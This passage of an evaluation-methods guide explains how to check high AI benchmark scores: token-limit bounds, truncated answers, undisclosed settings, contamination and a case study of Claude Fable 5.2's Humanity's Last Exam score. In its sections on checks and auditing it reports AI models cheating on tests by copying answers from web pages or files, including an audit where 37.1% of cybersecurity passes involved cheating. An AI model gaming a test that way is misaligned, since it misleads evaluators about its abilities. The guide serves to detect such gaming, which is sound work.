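When the evidence leaves a range of possible token counts, the evaluator should report the range. Suppose the new model's records include reasoning for 420 of the 500 fresh problems, which averaged 4,000 tokens each, including the answer. For the other 80, the evaluator knows only that each answer was 200 tokens long and that the limit on all output was 10,000 tokens per problem. The overall average must be between 3,392 and 4,960 tokens. If the old model averaged 5,500, the new one used fewer, but if the old model averaged 4,200, the evaluator can't tell which used more.

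Another option is to leave out the doubtful cases. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to give in to users, 892 replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped at the length limit, although their records reported as few as three output tokens. The researchers couldn't rule out hidden computation, so they kept the affected group of results out of their headline findings. Excluding cases is sensible when the remaining results can answer the question, but it can bias a score if the missing counts are mostly on hard problems.

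An evaluator can also put bounds on the new model's lead. Suppose the evaluator set a limit of 10,000 tokens for both models in the original example, but can't tell whether the limit covered the new model's hidden reasoning. Charges suggest that the new model used no more than 40,000 tokens on any problem. The evaluator reruns the old model on the fresh problems with a limit of 40,000, and its score rises from 70% to 73%.

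If the old model's score rises steadily between those limits, the new model's lead at an equal budget is between 1 and 4 points. Sampling error of about 3.3 points at each end widens that range to between −2.3 and 7.3 points, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that the new model is better.

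## What should an evaluator check before trusting a high score?

An evaluator can calculate bounds like these only from recorded settings, which published results often omit. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed how developers, leaderboards and benchmark authors described their tests on the seven benchmarks in the UK AISI study. They found 61 sources covering 89 setups and noted which limits each source reported.

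| Setting | Sources that don't give it |
|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 57 (93%) |
| Limit on cost | 57 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 (77%) |
| Token limit | 42 (69%) |
| Independent attempts per task | 34 (56%) |
| Submissions per attempt | 28 (46%) |

These are percentages of sources, not setups, and a source counts as giving a limit even if it gives one for only one of its setups. McFadyen and colleagues also give the number of sources as 60 in one place, but using that figure would change each percentage by less than two points.

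Some of the gaps are harmless. A limit on turns means little when the model replies only once, and a source may omit a limit because there wasn't one. Missing token limits are more serious, and they are much more common for some benchmarks than for others. Nine of the 12 FrontierMath sources give a token limit, mostly because Epoch AI, the research group behind that benchmark, publishes its settings. Readers can therefore see that Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 tokens to a million during 2025, and that scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Only one of the 20 sources for SWE-Bench Pro gives a token limit, and only four give the number of submissions, even though repeated submissions raised scores substantially on this benchmark in McFadyen and colleagues' own tests.

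For Humanity's Last Exam, two of nine sources give a token limit. The paper that introduced the benchmark allowed 8,192 output tokens, while Moonshot AI allowed its Kimi K2 Thinking model 96,000 thinking tokens.

### What official guidance asks for

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish scores over a range of budgets. Evaluators should also document repeated submissions, feedback and how they divided tokens between long and parallel attempts, and justify these choices by the purpose of the test. For example, a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs results at a large budget, while results at a small budget are more informative about what people with few resources could do. When a newer model does better, evaluators should if possible report whether it solved new tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, or needed fewer tokens.

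These recommendations don't cover contamination, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. Among other official bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report reasoning effort, and NIST has searched agents' logs for solutions that they found during a test. All of this is advice, and the survey shows how often developers publish scores without the recommended details.

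### Six checks, cheapest first

An evaluator who has doubts about a high score can work down this table and stop at the first check that undermines the claim.

| Check | Warning sign | Next action | If the check can't be done, don't conclude that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings and usage record | No effort setting, an undefined token limit, or counts that don't add up | Ask for the settings and inspect a raw record for each configuration | The model reasoned little, or more efficiently than another |
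| Look for truncated or empty answers | Many attempts that ended at a limit, or fewer marks than attempts | Rerun those attempts with a higher limit | A model that scored lower is less able |
| Read a sample of outputs | Correct answers copied from a web page or a file, or working that doesn't lead to the answer | Review every correct answer for the same fault | The model solved the tasks as intended |
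| Re-score saved outputs | A second reasonable scorer moves the score by as much as the claimed lead | Have people mark the replies on which the scorers disagree | A small lead reflects ability |
| Vary the token budget | The score is still rising at the limit | Raise the limit, or report the score as a lower bound | The score is the most the model can achieve |
| Run fresh questions | A drop that the difficulty of the new questions can't explain | Estimate recall, and ask the developer to search the training data | The score is free of memorised answers |

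The evaluator should check the settings, which takes minutes, for the token limit and which tokens count towards it. Which tokens count can matter more than the size of the limit. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model took in 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens over nine tests, a ratio of about 100 to one. On tasks like these, a limit of a million tokens would be generous for output alone but tight if it also covered input.

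To find truncated answers, the evaluator needs a log of why each attempt ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench, so the token limit is much more likely to have lowered scores on Terminal-Bench than on the other two. Timeouts and scoring faults can also lose results. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single model call reached a 90-minute time limit, and left out three of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because the scorer didn't reliably record a result.

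Truncation usually lowers a score, but it exaggerates a model's lead when the other model ran out of tokens more often. A score can also be too high if the evaluator drops unfinished attempts. If a model gets 60 of 100 problems right and runs out of tokens on 20, it scores 60% when the unfinished attempts count as failures and 75% when they are excluded.

Reading a sample of outputs is quick in relation to what it can reveal. If a share *s* of the correct answers has some fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* correct answers contains no faulty ones is:

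chance of missing the fault = (1 − *s*)^*n*

An evaluator should read a random sample of the correct answers, since those make the score high, and should check the record of tool calls as well as the final reply. A small sample is enough to reveal a common fault. In Kouremetis's audit of cybersecurity runs, 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating, so a reader able to recognise cheating would have had about a 99% chance of finding a case in a random sample of ten passes. Rare faults are much harder to rule out. Fifty clean answers exclude, with 95% confidence, only a fault that affects more than about 6% of correct answers.

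Re-scoring takes little work if someone has saved the outputs. It can also show that a conclusion holds even when the scores change. For example, when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, most scores fell, but their findings about longer and parallel attempts stayed the same.

Varying the budget is less expensive than it sounds, because one set of long runs can supply the results for every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its final score. An attempt counts as zero at any budget below that number and as its final score at any budget above it:

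score at budget *t* = sum of the final scores reached within *t* tokens ÷ number of attempts

Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed within 5 million tokens and 66 succeed within 10 million, the limit. The slope at the limit is then:

(66 − 60) ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens

That is far above the one point that McFadyen and colleagues treat as level, so this score is a lower bound. The calculation assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, but a model that is told about the limit might answer sooner. The evaluator should therefore also actually run the model with at least one smaller limit.

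Testing on fresh questions comes last because someone has to write them and show that they are as hard as the old ones. Keeping them private can be difficult too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required customers' data to be retained, and the foundation declined because it did not want to expose its private test set.

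### What an outsider can check

Most of these checks need more than a published score.

| What the evaluator has | What it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The published score and its description | Checking the stated settings and whether other scores are comparable | Individual answers |
| Outputs and logs from the published run | Finding truncation, reading a sample, re-scoring | Hidden reasoning and training data |
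| Access to the model through an API | A new run with its own usage records, budgets and fresh questions | What happened in the published run |
| The provider's internal records | Reading the raw reasoning, searching the training data, seeing which model answered | Proof that the records are complete |

An outsider with access to the model can produce a new score, but this doesn't verify the published one. A new score close to the published one is good support for it. If the new score is ten points lower, the developer may have used a better harness or a larger budget, and without the original settings the outsider can't tell whether the published score was inflated.

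The cost of a new run also limits what outsiders can check. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a run of 2,500 questions averaging 25,000 output tokens each would cost $2,500, before any charge for input or tools. Running a random sample of 200 questions would reduce that to $200, and if the model scored about 74%, the 95% interval would be about ±6 points. A sample that size could expose a grossly inflated score but could not confirm a lead of a few points.

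### Checking a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools as 74.2%, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If the test used all 2,500 questions, sampling error would be only about ±1.7 points, so luck in the choice of questions is a minor concern.

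Some of the settings are available. Anthropic says that scores are for each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted, and this benchmark's entry has no such note. The safeguards that limit the model's answers on biology and cybersecurity were on. The product page doesn't list the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, the grader or any screening for contamination. It refers readers to the model's system card, a longer technical document, for the methods, so an evaluator should look there before calling any of them undisclosed.

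The safeguards make it unclear whose score this is. When they flag a query, Anthropic's applications usually send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology. Customers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. The 74.2% could therefore include answers from other models, or refusals that count as wrong. If the safeguards flagged a share *f* of the questions, and a share *o* of those still received a correct answer from a fallback model, Fable's own accuracy on the rest would be:

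*a* = (0.742 − *f* × *o*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on this benchmark. At that rate, Fable 5.2's accuracy on the questions it answered itself could range from 71.6% (if the fallback models got every flagged question right) to 81.5% (if every flagged question counted as wrong). The true range is probably narrower, because no fallback model is likely to get every question right. Fable 5.2 may also refuse fewer questions, since Anthropic has changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

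Anthropic could settle whether safeguards affected Fable's score on Humanity's Last Exam by running Mythos on the same test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, the product page lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards seem to have made little difference there. The page gives no Mythos score for Humanity's Last Exam, which probably has more biology questions than a test of command-line work.

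Contamination is a bigger worry, because the benchmark has been public since early 2025 and a model with web access may find its answers online. Anthropic has dealt with this risk before. A web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam* summarises the relevant part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026:

- The tools were web search, page retrieval and running code, including code that called other tools.
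- The model could use up to 3 million tokens in total, and the harness condensed its context every 50,000 tokens.
- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.
- A blocklist kept the model away from sites known to discuss the benchmark.
- Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed every transcript for answers taken from such sites, and confirmed cases counted as wrong.

Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. This is good disclosure, and it answers most of the questions the Fable 5.2 product page leaves open. However, a blocklist covers only known sites, a model reviewing transcripts can miss a copied answer, and neither catches answers remembered from training. An evaluator also can't assume that Anthropic used the same tools, budget or screening seven months later.

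Independent testing has not yet confirmed or contradicted the 74.2% score. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at maximum effort with the fallback models on, and it ranked first of 74 models on the company's index, but that index uses HLE-Diamond, the revised set of 1,000 questions. The model used 275 million output tokens in that run, almost four times the median for comparable models.

An outsider could also run new questions. Fable models have a default data retention period of 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation objected to testing Fable 5 for that reason, but Anthropic allows eligible customers to use Fable 5.2 without retention for now. The outsider couldn't run a baseline without reasoning, because Fable 5.2 rejects requests to turn thinking off.

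An evaluator can accept from the product page that Anthropic's system, with Fable 5.2 as its main model, scored 74.2% at the highest effort and with tools. The page is not enough to show that Fable 5.2 would keep its 17-point lead over GPT-6 Astra if both had the same token budget, or that it worked out its answers without having seen them in training or online.

### A reporting template

A developer could publish everything needed for the early checks in a table of this length. The right-hand column shows the template filled in from the Fable 5.2 product page, with a dash for each item the page doesn't give. The document's date belongs in the report too, since Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview system card the day after publishing it.

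| Item | What to report | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, safeguards, and any other model that answered | Fable 5.2, safeguards on; share answered by other models – |
| Benchmark | Version, number of questions, and any left out | Humanity's Last Exam; version and number – |
| Harness | Prompt, tools, web access, and time and turn limits | "With tools"; details – |
| Reasoning effort | The setting used for each model | Highest available |
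| Token limit | The number, and whether it covers input, visible output and hidden reasoning | – |
| Tokens used | Each kind separately, with missing counts marked as missing | – |
| Attempts | Attempts per question, submissions per attempt, feedback, and how the final answer was chosen | – |
| Unfinished answers | Numbers truncated, empty, refused or timed out, and how each was marked | – |
| Scorer | Program or judge model, with its version and error rate | – |
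| Contamination | Searches of training data, fresh questions, blocked sites and transcript review | – |
| Uncertainty | A range for the score, and results for each question | – |
| Access | Which outputs and logs outsiders can inspect | – |
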